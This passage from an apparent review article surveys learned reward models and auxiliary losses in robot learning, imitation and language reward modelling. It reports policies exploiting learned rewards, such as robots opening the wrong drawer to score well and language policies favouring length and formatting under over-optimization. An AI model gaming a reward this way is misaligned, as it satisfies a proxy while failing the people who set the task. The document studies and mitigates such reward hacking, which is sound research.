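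The true return is only an indirect test of whether the policy exploited the learned reward, and the REED papers do not report the comparison of learned scores that Tien and colleagues used to distinguish exploitation from failed reinforcement learning. New labels could also have corrected an exploit during training. With 50 labels, the published settings imply ten rounds of labelling over roughly the first 200,000 of the 500,000 steps on walker-walk. The policy trained against a fixed reward only after those rounds ended.

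### Recent rewards that predict progress

REED uses its dynamics model only to train features. If a policy trains inside a learned dynamics model, it can also exploit the model's errors. *RENEW* (2026) describes a maze-solving agent whose model lets it teleport through walls, and argues that preferences about reward can reinforce this exploit. RENEW instead asks people which imagined clip is more plausible and uses their answers to train the dynamics model, replacing the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with each clip's log-likelihood.

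Many recent robot rewards predict progress through a task instead of the next state. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, survey these methods and warn that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress faithfully. Rewards learned from the order of frames can track elapsed time instead of progress, as can rewards trained with the temporal distance loss.

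Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on over a million recordings, with three losses added together:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ.

The progress loss trains the model to predict t/T at frame t of a successful video with T frames, and the success loss trains it to predict whether the task is complete. The preference loss trains it to compare two videos. Liang and colleagues call the preference loss auxiliary because policies train on the progress output. Several features of the training data make elapsed time a poor predictor of progress. Every video has eight frames, whatever its original length. Some videos run backwards for part of the time, and their progress targets fall during those parts. If a video does not match its instruction, its progress target is zero throughout.

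The table compares versions trained with and without the preference loss on recordings from places and robots outside the training data. "Time correlation" is the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful videos. "Ranking" is the rank correlation between final scores and the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts.

| Training | Time correlation | Ranking |
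|---|---|---|
| Without preference loss | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With preference loss | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With preference loss and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

A clock would correlate perfectly with time, so this measure cannot detect a reward that merely tracks time. Training the model to compare videos as well improved the ranking substantially. In two simulated tasks with five runs each, policies learned fastest on the reward with the best ranking. These experiments used similar models trained on a smaller simulated dataset. They show that the preference loss improved the reward, but not which visual features changed.

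### Opening the wrong drawer

Liang and colleagues noticed that RoboReward, a competing model that rates videos from 1 to 5, often gave the top score to a robot that picked up the wrong object. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested both models with such distractors present. In their main task, a simulated robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. They froze each reward model, trained a policy on it, and used the simulator's record of the drawers to count successes and wrong-drawer openings. Before training, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer without completing the task 14.1% of the time. The table shows how these rates changed after training, in percentage points.

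| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on Robometer would count as an improvement by true return, the measure used in the REED papers. The policy got better at the task but also learned to exploit the reward. The effect carried over to a real robot, where the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% for policies trained on true completion.

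Robometer's overall accuracy had also looked good. Given one success and one failure from the initial policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise, so the overall accuracy hid the problem. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to videos in which the middle drawer opened. This is good evidence that its reward depended on a drawer opening but not on which drawer the instruction named.

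To explain why both outcomes increased, they use the policy that exactly maximises reward with a KL penalty of weight β. Under this policy, the probability of an outcome c is

p_β(c) = p_0(c) · E[exp(r/β) | c] / E[exp(r/β)],

where p_0 is its initial probability and the averages are over the initial policy's behaviour. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so both were bound to increase, even though the reward ranked them in the right order. In a second task, stacking cubes, Luo and colleagues used this reasoning before training to predict which of three arrangements would lead to exploitation. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

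Robometer has a preference loss and was trained on mismatched instructions, so neither is enough to prevent this failure. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene. They did not retrain Robometer with any of its losses removed, so we cannot tell whether the progress loss made the problem worse. They also did not test a next-state loss like REED's. There is no clear reason to expect one to help, since both drawers have the same dynamics and the instruction determines which one is correct.

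The paper's own fix leaves the reward model unchanged but alters the images it scores. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction does not name to its original position and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images. With this fix, wrong-drawer openings rose by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1. The method works only if training takes place in a simulator and someone can specify which objects are irrelevant.

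## Robot imitation: general-purpose losses against losses that say what to ignore

Returning irrelevant objects to their places before scoring a video requires someone to decide first which objects are irrelevant. Developers can also build that kind of decision into an auxiliary loss. Three robot learning studies show how such targeted losses compare with general-purpose ones such as reconstruction. Two of them use an expert's recordings instead of comparisons, so their reward comes from a different kind of network.

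### How a discriminator becomes a reward

In adversarial imitation, a network called the discriminator sees states from an expert's recordings and states that the learner has just visited. It outputs D(s), an estimate of the probability that state s came from the expert. In the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), training the discriminator maximises

E_expert[log D(s)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s))].

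The learner's policy then trains on a reward such as

r(s) = −log(1 − D(s)).

A state with D = 0.99 gets a reward of 4.6, one with D = 0.5 gets 0.69, and one with D = 0.01 gets 0.01. The policy and the discriminator train in alternation. If the policy finds a state whose reward is too high, the discriminator can learn that such states now come from the policy, which lowers the reward there. Exploits should therefore not last as long as they do with a frozen reward.

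The labels record who produced a state, though, and not how good it is. With unlimited data, the best discriminator is

D*(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_L(s)),

where p_E and p_L are the probabilities of s under the expert and the learner. Any difference between the two affects this ratio. If the expert's gripper is lighter in colour than the learner's, D* is close to 0 for every state the learner can reach, and the reward is close to 0 whether the robot lifts the block or misses it. A spurious feature in a preference-based reward usually gives the policy something wrong to pursue. Here it may leave the policy with nothing to pursue, because a robot cannot repaint its gripper.

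*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains why the discriminator's reliance on spurious features grows as the learner improves. At first the discriminator can identify the learner by its clumsy behaviour. Once that behaviour resembles the expert's, only spurious features separate the two. If there are none, the output of the ideal discriminator, D*, approaches ½ everywhere, so even D* does not provide a lasting description of the task.

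A discriminator can also respond to the right feature and still be a poor reward. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained one for Klask, a tabletop game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into a goal. When they varied only the distance between peg and ball in states from expert play, the discriminator's output fell steadily as the distance grew, but it stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. The policy drifted passively towards the centre of the board. Sohm and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have told the expert from the learner by the size of their actions, because the expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second and the learner's nearly always reached 1.0. But the discriminator was right only 55% to 60% of the time, so it cannot have made full use of that difference.

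### Five general-purpose losses against image augmentation

In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022) tested whether auxiliary losses help imitation from images. For their GAIL experiments, they pre-trained an encoder with one of five losses, then used it to initialise both the discriminator and the policy. Three of the losses were next-image prediction, action inference and a variational autoencoder (VAE). The other two were contrastive. SimCLR matches altered copies of the same image, and the temporal version matches frames eight steps apart.

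The baseline was GAIL with image augmentation, which randomly rotates, blurs or otherwise alters the discriminator's training images. The table shows average returns in five of the ten tasks. All columns after the first use augmentation.

| Task | No augmentation | Augmentation only | Forward dynamics | Inverse dynamics | SimCLR | Temporal contrastive | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 75 | 449 | 380 | 320 | 265 | 360 | 375 |
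| Finger-spin | 0 | 868 | 868 | 886 | 800 | 748 | 868 |
| Reacher-easy | 89 | 221 | 53 | 73 | 21 | 118 | 122 |
| CoinRun, new levels | 2.8 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| MoveToCorner | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

In finger-spin, augmentation had a far larger effect than any of the losses, and GAIL scored zero without it. The full results contain 70 comparisons between a loss and augmentation alone, counting training levels and new levels separately. Eight showed significant improvements at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce three or four. Four of the eight came from CoinRun, a platform game where both dynamics losses raised the score by more than 70%, so that gain is probably real. In cheetah-run and reacher-easy, all five losses averaged lower scores than the baseline.

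Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments with behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions without learning a reward. Pre-training again gave no consistent benefit. Joint training with any of the five losses raised the cheetah-run score slightly, from 690 to between 716 and 724. In MatchRegions, a task with coloured regions, joint training with the temporal contrastive loss cut the score from 0.43 to 0.01, although pre-training with the same loss left it at 0.41.

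The two methods also differed when the researchers changed the colours in MoveToRegion, where the robot must enter a marked area. Pre-training raised the score for behavioural cloning with augmentation from 0.54 to between 0.97 and 1.00, but GAIL with pre-training scored between 0.65 and 0.69, against 0.67 for the baseline. The discriminator is not used after the policy is trained, so this test cannot show whether the reward depended on colour.

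Saliency maps suggest one explanation for the uneven results. In CoinRun, the SimCLR encoder responded mainly to the background, which shifts as the agent moves and so makes frames easy to tell apart. In finger-spin, where the background hardly changes, it responded to the moving objects. SimCLR's GAIL score in CoinRun was the lowest, which is consistent with this explanation, but no experiment altered the backgrounds to test it.

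Chen and colleagues also found that VAE features in CoinRun grouped states by expected return better than by the expert's next action, which suggests that auxiliary losses might suit learning rewards more than learning policies. Their GAIL results give this idea little support, but Chen and colleagues point out that a GAIL discriminator does not generally converge to a valid reward, so the experiment does not test the idea directly.

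Researchers who augment training images with small rotations and blur are assuming that these changes don't matter. That assumption can be wrong. In finger-spin, similar augmentation lowered behavioural cloning's score from 940 to 730, probably because the best action depends on the finger's angle. The general-purpose losses were therefore being compared with augmentation, which is itself a crude way to specify what to ignore.

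### Training on frames where nothing has happened

Żołna and colleagues argue that general-purpose regularisation cannot solve the problem in every case. A discriminator must detect where the blocks are to reward lifting one, but the labels do not indicate which block is the target and which are clutter, so someone has to add that information.

TRAIL constrains the discriminator using two "constraining sets", one of expert images and one of learner images, chosen to differ only in irrelevant features. The simplest choice is the first ten frames of each episode, before the arm has done anything useful. If the discriminator can still tell expert from learner in these frames, it must be using something like gripper colour or the blocks' starting positions.

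Write G(E, L) for the usual GAIL objective on a batch of expert images E and learner images L. With Ê and L̂ drawn from the constraining sets, the discriminator maximises

G(E, L) − 1[accuracy on Ê and L̂ ≥ ½] · G(Ê, L̂).

The second term reverses the normal training on the early frames, so the discriminator unlearns whatever it uses to tell them apart. The bracket equals 1 while accuracy is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. Without this condition, the discriminator could learn to misclassify those frames with high confidence, which would still require the spurious feature.

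The researchers tested TRAIL on simulated robot arms, with 100 human demonstrations per task. They also ended each episode once the learner seemed to be succeeding, so that the discriminator would rarely see success labelled as the learner's. The next table gives approximate scores out of 200 for this method with and without the constraint.

| Task | Constraint | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
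|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | No | 165 | 115 |
| | Yes | 155 | 165 |
| Lift a block with two others present | No | 30 | 5 |
| | Yes | 180 | 10 |

With two irrelevant blocks on the table, adding TRAIL's constraint took the learner from failure to near-complete success, but only when combined with augmentation. In another test, where the expert's gripper was a different colour from the learner's, the unconstrained method got worse, while TRAIL outperformed the human expert.

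The unconstrained discriminator gave values near 1 to the demonstrations it had trained on and below 0.5 to 25 new demonstrations of the same task, so it was recognising particular recordings. TRAIL's discriminator gave similar values to both sets. Żołna and colleagues then started the learner's episodes from block positions copied from the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could not use memorised positions to tell the learner's episodes from the demonstrations. The unconstrained method improved greatly, which confirms that the positions had been part of the problem.

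"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" (TRAIL) also tested a completely spurious reward, which gave 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every learner frame. In the plain lifting task, policies trained on it still reached about half of TRAIL's score, presumably because the learner also trained on stored demonstrations. With the extra blocks, they scored below 5. A moderate score in an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator encodes anything about the learner's behaviour.

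A small discriminator on a frozen, randomly initialised encoder worked reasonably well with the extra blocks, though less well than TRAIL. Random features make the block positions harder to memorise, so an untrained encoder can be safer than one that is free to learn a shortcut.

To address the same problem, *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) proposes a penalty on spurious features that does not require anyone to specify separate training environments. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2025) reports that ordinary adversarial imitation performs poorly when the expert's video looks different from the learner's. Its method converts pairs of successive frames into an event-based image, which is then given to the discriminator. This also builds in an assumption about what is relevant, but through the input instead of the loss.

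### Asking people which behaviours are alike

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, return to rewards learned from comparisons, but first train the encoder on a different question. A person watches three robot movements and picks the two that are most alike. Two movements should seem alike if they share the features the person cares about, even if the arm takes quite different paths. For a similar pair A and P and an odd one out N, the loss is

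L = max(‖φ(A) − φ(P)‖² − ‖φ(A) − φ(N)‖² + α, 0),

plus the same expression with A and P exchanged. It reaches zero when the similar pair is closer together than either is to N by a margin α. The encoder then stays frozen while a small network on top learns each person's reward from comparisons.

In the main simulation, an arm carries a cup near a laptop and a person, and each movement is represented by 2,037 numbers. The true rewards combine four features: height above the table, whether the cup is upright, and the distances to the laptop and the person. With 1,000 similarity answers, a linear model recovered these features more accurately from SIRL's encoder than from any alternative. Rewards built on SIRL's encoder also ranked unseen pairs most accurately.

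Rewards built on a VAE encoder did about as well as the other baselines in a small grid world, but much worse with the arm. Starting SIRL from the VAE encoder helped in the grid world and hurt with the arm. This fits the expectation that reconstruction favours whatever accounts for most of the input, which for the arm is joint positions and rotations.

The VAE used no human answers, so that comparison alone cannot show whether similarity questions are a good use of people's time. Bobu and colleagues therefore trained other encoders on an equal number of preference answers, from one simulated person or several. SIRL beat these encoders too, and they often did no better than a random encoder. An encoder trained on one person's preferences may learn features that merely correlate with that person's reward, or miss features that matter to someone else.

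The simulated people judged similarity by the same four features that determined the true rewards, which is almost as generous as the hand-written "scratched" indicator. The effects were smaller in a study with ten real people, who each answered 100 similarity questions. The encoder from that study was about twice as good as a random one at predicting two features, and it led to significantly more accurate rewards, even for people whose answers had not been used to train it. The researchers did not include a VAE in this study, and they told the participants which two features mattered. They also trained no policies on any of the rewards, so SIRL's effect on over-optimization is unknown.

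*Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024) later used SIRL to judge which alternative goal is closest to what a person asked for. SIRL ranked the simulated person's preferred alternative first 12 times, while a similarity measure from a pre-trained model and a language model each did so 9 times. The paper attributes the advantage to SIRL's access to the simulated person's internal state, which the other methods lacked.

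### Is human knowledge the reason they win?

The targeted losses use mostly standard formulas. SIRL's loss is an ordinary contrastive loss, and TRAIL's is the discriminator's own loss with the sign reversed. They differ from general-purpose losses in their data, because a person decides which behaviours count as alike or which frames contain no task information. This human knowledge about relevance is the most likely reason they succeed.

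However, the direct comparisons are incomplete. Żołna and colleagues did not pre-train their discriminators with dynamics or contrastive losses, and Chen and colleagues did not test TRAIL's constraint. SIRL was compared with a general-purpose loss in the same experiment, but only with reconstruction, which is at a disadvantage because of the size of the input. A dynamics loss might have done better with the robot arm.

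The effort needed to specify what to ignore varies greatly between methods. TRAIL needs no additional data, only the decision to treat early frames as containing no task behaviour. SIRL needs hundreds of answers, and 100 were too few to produce a useful encoder in the arm simulation. Some participants in its user study also found it hard to weigh one feature against another.

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, reduce this labelling effort by using choices that people make anyway. While 25 participants customised a small robot's sounds, videos and head movements, the system recorded which options they tried and which they ignored. Each training example for the contrastive loss combines two options from one group with a third from the other. In a study with 42 other people, the resulting features contained more of the information needed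 to predict preferences than self-supervised features did, and learning a person's preferences took fewer interactions. These labels take less effort to collect but are cruder, because the paper counts an option as ignored if the participant never tried it, even if they did not scroll far enough to find it.

A language model can also supply the knowledge. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, gave one an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and asked which of 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. Their reward model learns from demonstrations, with an auxiliary loss

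L_mask = Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s with entry j perturbed) − r(s)|,

where m_j is 1 for relevant entries and 0 for the rest. Unlike a loss on the encoder alone, this directly penalises a reward that depends on an irrelevant entry. A model that received the instruction but had no such loss needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform equally well.

### When the knowledge is incomplete or wrong

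According to Żołna and colleagues, constraining sets help even when they capture only some kinds of irrelevance. That is plausible, but their experiments did not isolate this effect by deliberately leaving one kind out. Early frames don't contain spurious features that appear only later, such as the jerkiness of a human operator's movements. Including too many frames is also harmful. TRAIL worked with anywhere from 1 to 20 early frames but gradually got worse with more, presumably because later frames show task behaviour that the discriminator should not unlearn.

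Overlooking a feature could be more serious for SIRL. If people don't consider the feature when they judge similarity, the loss doesn't train the encoder to represent it, and may even train the encoder to ignore it. SIRL worked best with a frozen encoder, so later comparisons could not restore the missing feature.

The penalty tolerated errors in the language model's masks better than deletion did. Deleting the irrelevant entries worked nearly as well as the penalty when the masks were perfect, but it performed poorly with the language model's masks, while the penalty still did better than using no mask. When a mask wrongly marks an entry as irrelevant, deletion removes that entry completely, whereas the demonstrations can still outweigh a penalty. On a real robot, the researchers used each reward to choose the best movement from a fixed set. Compared with using no mask, the shortfall in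 true reward was 59% smaller with perfect masks and 45% smaller with the language model's masks.

Vague instructions made the masks worse. For instructions about a single feature, 79% of the entries the language model marked as relevant really were, and it missed no relevant entries. When the instruction left out the object or the relation, as in "Stay away", only 53% of the marked entries were relevant, and the model missed 9% of the relevant ones. Asking the model to clarify the instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path raised the share of marked entries that were relevant to 71%, but the share of relevant entries it missed rose to 12%.

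Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, whose reward model learned from stated reasons, tested the effect of removing most of those reasons. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on picking up the larger cube after the colour swap was 78%, close to the 82% with reasons for every comparison. A program generated all the reasons, so none of them was mistaken.

A stated reason can also be true but incomplete. The strict version of the method penalises any difference in reward that the stated reason does not account for. A looser version requires only that the stated reason account for more of the difference than everything else. When size was the sole reason, the strict version scored 82% and the looser one 63%. In another experiment, each comparison came with one of several possible reasons, and background colour was the spurious feature. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds,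 the looser version scored 79% and 90% on two pushing tasks, against 71% and 76% for the strict one. Ordinary training, without either version, scored 23% and 11%.

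## Language reward models that keep a text-generation loss

A language reward model usually starts from a language model that has already learned useful features from text. An auxiliary loss can therefore be used to preserve those features, whereas in most of the robot and game experiments it had to create them. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) takes the preserving approach with GRM (Generalizable Reward Model), a network trained to keep generating text while it learns to score text.

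### One encoder with two heads

Developers normally remove the language head, the final layer that turns the encoder's features into probabilities for the next token, and put a reward head with random weights in its place. GRM keeps both heads on the same encoder and minimises

L = (1 − α) L_pref + α L_text.

Write p(y) for the probability that the language head gives to an answer y, p_ref(y) for the probability under the original model, and y⁺ and y⁻ for the preferred and rejected answers. The researchers tried three versions of L_text, all with β = 0.1:

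- DPO: −log σ(β log [p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺)] − β log [p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻)])
- DPO without a reference model: −log σ(β log [p(y⁺)/p(y⁻)])
- SFT: −log σ(β log p(y⁺))

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Both DPO versions of the text-generation loss train the language head to predict the preference a second time, so they are auxiliary only in a loose sense. The SFT version uses the preference label only to choose which answer to imitate.

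The text loss has more influence than its default weight of α = 0.01 suggests, because it can be much larger than the preference loss. If an answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, log p is about −139 and the SFT loss is 13.9, while the preference loss of an untrained reward model is 0.69. For answers of this length, the SFT loss is almost exactly β (here 0.1) times the ordinary imitation loss, −log p(y⁺), which would explain why the ordinary loss worked about as well when Yang and colleagues gave it a tenth of the weight. Accuracy on unfamiliar data was higher with α between 0 and 0.1 than at either value.

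### How a new head distorts the features

One argument for GRM comes from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022). As a small example of the mechanism, suppose the true score is 2x₁ + 2x₂, the pretrained encoder computes the single feature x₁ + x₂, and the head multiplies this feature by a number v. Every training example has x₂ = 0.

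If the encoder is frozen, the head learns v = 2, which is right for all inputs. If both parts train together from v = 0 on a squared-error loss, the encoder's weight on x₁ rises from 1 to 1.60 while v rises to only 1.25. Their product is 2, so the training examples fit perfectly. But the encoder's weight on x₂ is still 1, because no training example could change it. The learned score is therefore 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which gives x₂ too little weight because the head adapted to the encoder's larger weight on x₁.

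Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. Training the whole network gave an average accuracy of 59.3% on ten test sets that differed from the training images, compared with 66.2% for training only the head. On images similar to the training ones, training the whole network did better, averaging 85.1% compared with 82.9%. Training the head first and then the whole network gave the best averages on both, 68.9% on the different images and 85.7% on the similar ones. This method needs no auxiliary loss, and Yang and colleagues did not compare GRM with it.

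The theory requires good pretrained features and a large shift in the data. The frozen-encoder results below suggest that the pretrained features were not good enough for preferences.

### The argument from an adversarial policy

The other argument starts from a more demanding training goal. The reward should fit the comparisons and also leave little for a policy π to exploit:

min over r of { L_pref + γ · max over π of ( E_π[r] − β KL(π, p_ref) ) }.

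The policy that achieves the inner maximum is the one that Luo and colleagues used to explain the wrong-drawer openings, written here for a single answer:

π*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The maximum itself is the average of β log Z, which is large when the reward gives high scores to answers that the original model could easily write.

Yang and colleagues then assume that the preferred answers have an average score of zero, which makes the maximum equal to −β times the average of (log π*(y⁺) − log p_ref(y⁺)). Limiting what the adversary can gain is therefore the same as training π* to imitate the preferred answers with an SFT loss. Rewriting part of the preference loss in terms of π* gives the DPO loss.

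This derivation applies to π*, which the reward determines completely. Yang and colleagues relax it by replacing π* with the language head, which has its own weights and shares only the encoder with the reward head. The reward head could then give an absurd answer a huge score without increasing the text loss.

The exact version is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible answer. The researchers tested a shortcut that leaves out Z and only pushes up the scores of preferred answers. It helped little with 400,000 comparisons and gave no consistent benefit with 40,000. Because Z is the term that pushes other scores down, a test without it was not a fair test of the adversarial argument. That argument is a reason to include GRM's text loss, but it does not guarantee that GRM resists exploitation.

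### Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons

Yang and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. They tested the models on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback and on two datasets from other sources. One was HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the other was a set of human judgements of answers to the MT-Bench questions.

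| Comparisons | Reward model | Held-out | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen encoder | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| | Preference loss only | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| | GRM, SFT | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| | Preference loss only | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| | Average of three models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| | GRM, DPO | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
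| | GRM, DPO without reference | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| | GRM, SFT | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| | Preference loss only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| | Average of three models | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| | GRM, DPO | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| | GRM, DPO without reference | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 |
| | GRM, SFT | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The SFT version raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4% to 79.8% with the larger training set and from 70.3% to 78.7% with the smaller one. The gains on held-out pairs were much smaller, as one would expect if the loss mainly protects features that the training comparisons do not test. GRM's default reward head also has a hidden layer that the baseline lacks, but the lower scores at α = 0 suggest that the head does not explain the whole gain.

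The evidence that ordinary training distorts the pretrained features is weak. The frozen encoder beat ordinary training only on HHH-Alignment, when both were trained on 8,000 comparisons. With 40,000 or more, ordinary training did better on every test, so changing the pretrained features did more good than harm. Most of these runs used LoRA, which may already have limited the distortion because it trains small added matrices instead of the original weights.

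Yang and colleagues also tried computing the text loss on web pages, papers and books instead of preferred answers, so that this loss carried no information about preferences. With 400,000 comparisons, this version matched the SFT version, scoring 79.2% on HHH-Alignment and 74.3% on MT-Bench. With 40,000, it kept half of the gain on HHH-Alignment and nearly all of it on MT-Bench. This is the best support for the idea that preserving general language features helps, although training on preferred answers evidently adds something when comparisons are scarce.

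The results were less consistent on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. With 40,000 comparisons and a linear reward head, DPO without a reference lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's average from 64.5% to 61.7% and its reasoning accuracy from 64.8% to 51.2%, while the SFT version raised reasoning accuracy to 77.0%. With the same amount of data, the SFT version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 68.2% to 78.3%, and reasoning again accounted for most of the change. The paper does not report how much these scores vary between training runs, so it is hard to know how much of these changes is due to chance.

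A later retest gave mixed results. Wang, Gan and colleagues (*GRAM*, 2025) added the SFT loss to two other language models, using 400,000 comparisons from the same collection. The RewardBench average rose from 74.1% to 77.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model but fell from 72.8% to 71.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model also got worse on held-out pairs and on HHH-Alignment.

The released models show moderate gains. Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter GRM scored 87.0% on RewardBench, against 84.7% for FsfairX, a reward model with the same base model and training data but no text loss. The model card *GRM Gemma 2B sftreg*, by Ray2333, the account that publishes the GRM models, lists 75.3% for a 2-billion-parameter version and 73.7% for its baseline. Further training on Skywork, a smaller, high-quality preference set, brought the GRM version to 84.7%. A model trained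 on Skywork without a GRM stage reached 80.5%, according to Ray2333's *Gemma 2B rewardmodel ft*. The GRM version had also been trained on an extra set of comparisons, so the text loss may not explain that difference.

### Proxy scores and gold scores

To test exploitation, Yang and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, 20,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter policy. The proxies, which are reward models trained on the gold model's labels, had 2 or 7 billion parameters. All scores start at zero.

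Best-of-n sampling used values of n from 1 to 405, corresponding to a KL divergence of 0 to 5. With a 7-billion-parameter proxy reward model, ordinary training led to over-optimization. GRM reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for ordinary training.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, exploited the rewards more strongly. When policies were trained on the baselines, their gold scores soon began to fall as their proxy scores rose, whereas with GRM both scores rose. The published settings give the KL penalty a weight of zero, so the policy was not penalized for moving away from its starting point. The experiment is therefore a severe test of the reward, but it does not show how much GRM helps when developers use the usual penalty.

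Flipping 25% of the labels at random made over-optimization worse for most of the 2-billion-parameter baselines, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 under both methods and did not decline much afterwards. The experiment does not show how GRM would respond to systematic labelling errors, because random flips do not favour any particular feature. A labeller who consistently mistakes confidence for accuracy, for example, would give the encoder a spurious feature to learn.

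### What the gold model cannot reveal

Yang and colleagues say that the text loss helps prevent reliance on spurious features. In their optimization experiments, GRM's reward stayed closer to the gold model's. But the gold model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, and it also labelled the proxies' data. If it scores answers higher just for being long, a proxy that learns to do the same will match it more closely, and a policy that writes longer answers will get a higher gold score.

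*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as bold text. On "hard" pairs, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, a model that, judging by its name, is the gold model was right only 35.3% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. On "easy" pairs, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, it was right 87.1% of the time. A policy could therefore raise its gold score by adding detail and formatting to a wrong answer.

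Yang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to compare the policies' responses to 100 prompts after PPO. The policy trained on GRM won 68% of comparisons and lost 27% with the 2-billion-parameter reward model, and won 73% and lost 21% with the larger one. GPT-4o was not trained on the same comparisons as the proxy, but it may rate the same styles highly. In one published example, the user has already said that the kite is a simple diamond and the wind is light, but the GRM policy replies with a long list under bold headings that begins with choosing a kite. The researchers describe this response as more informative.

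The same benchmark offers a more direct test of the text loss:

| Reward model | Easy | Same style | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, no text loss | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| GRM with SFT loss | 83.5 | 72.7 | 48.6 |
| GRM, later version | 86.2 | 70.6 | 45.1 |

The first two models share a base model and training data, though their training procedures may differ in other ways. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is 43 points without the text loss and 35 points with it. This is the best evidence that the loss reduces reliance on style, but GRM still does no better than chance on hard pairs. The third model, which appears to have had further preference training, scores higher on RewardBench (91.5% against 87.0%) but lower on hard pairs, so its higher RewardBench score may have come with more reliance on style.

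To predict the next token, a model needs features that indicate when an exclamation mark or an asterisk is likely. A text-generation loss should therefore preserve style features in the encoder along with content features, and the preference loss can still use either kind.

### Surface biases in a released GRM model

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026), Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida measured five surface features in a 2-billion-parameter GRM model and in FsfairX. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the text loss, because the models differ in size and base model and, according to Ray2333's model card, this GRM model was trained further on Skywork after the text-loss stage.

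The accuracy columns below split RewardBench pairs by whether the better answer has more or less of the feature. The "chosen" columns use a separate set of answers without human labels. They give the share of selected pairs in which the reward model's highest-scoring answer had more of the feature than its lowest-scoring one.

| Feature | GRM accuracy, more / less | FsfairX accuracy, more / less | GRM chosen | FsfairX chosen |
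|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89.9 / 89.3 | 95.1 / 77.9 | 54.9 | 63.2 |
| Paragraph breaks | 92.8 / 90.7 | 93.2 / 75.6 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| Words shared with the prompt | 92.2 / 89.9 | 79.5 / 82.5 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| Exclamation marks | 94.3 / 85.6 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 67.6 | 52.0 |
| Bold text | 94.0 / 100.0 | 94.0 / 66.7 | 65.3 | 67.1 |

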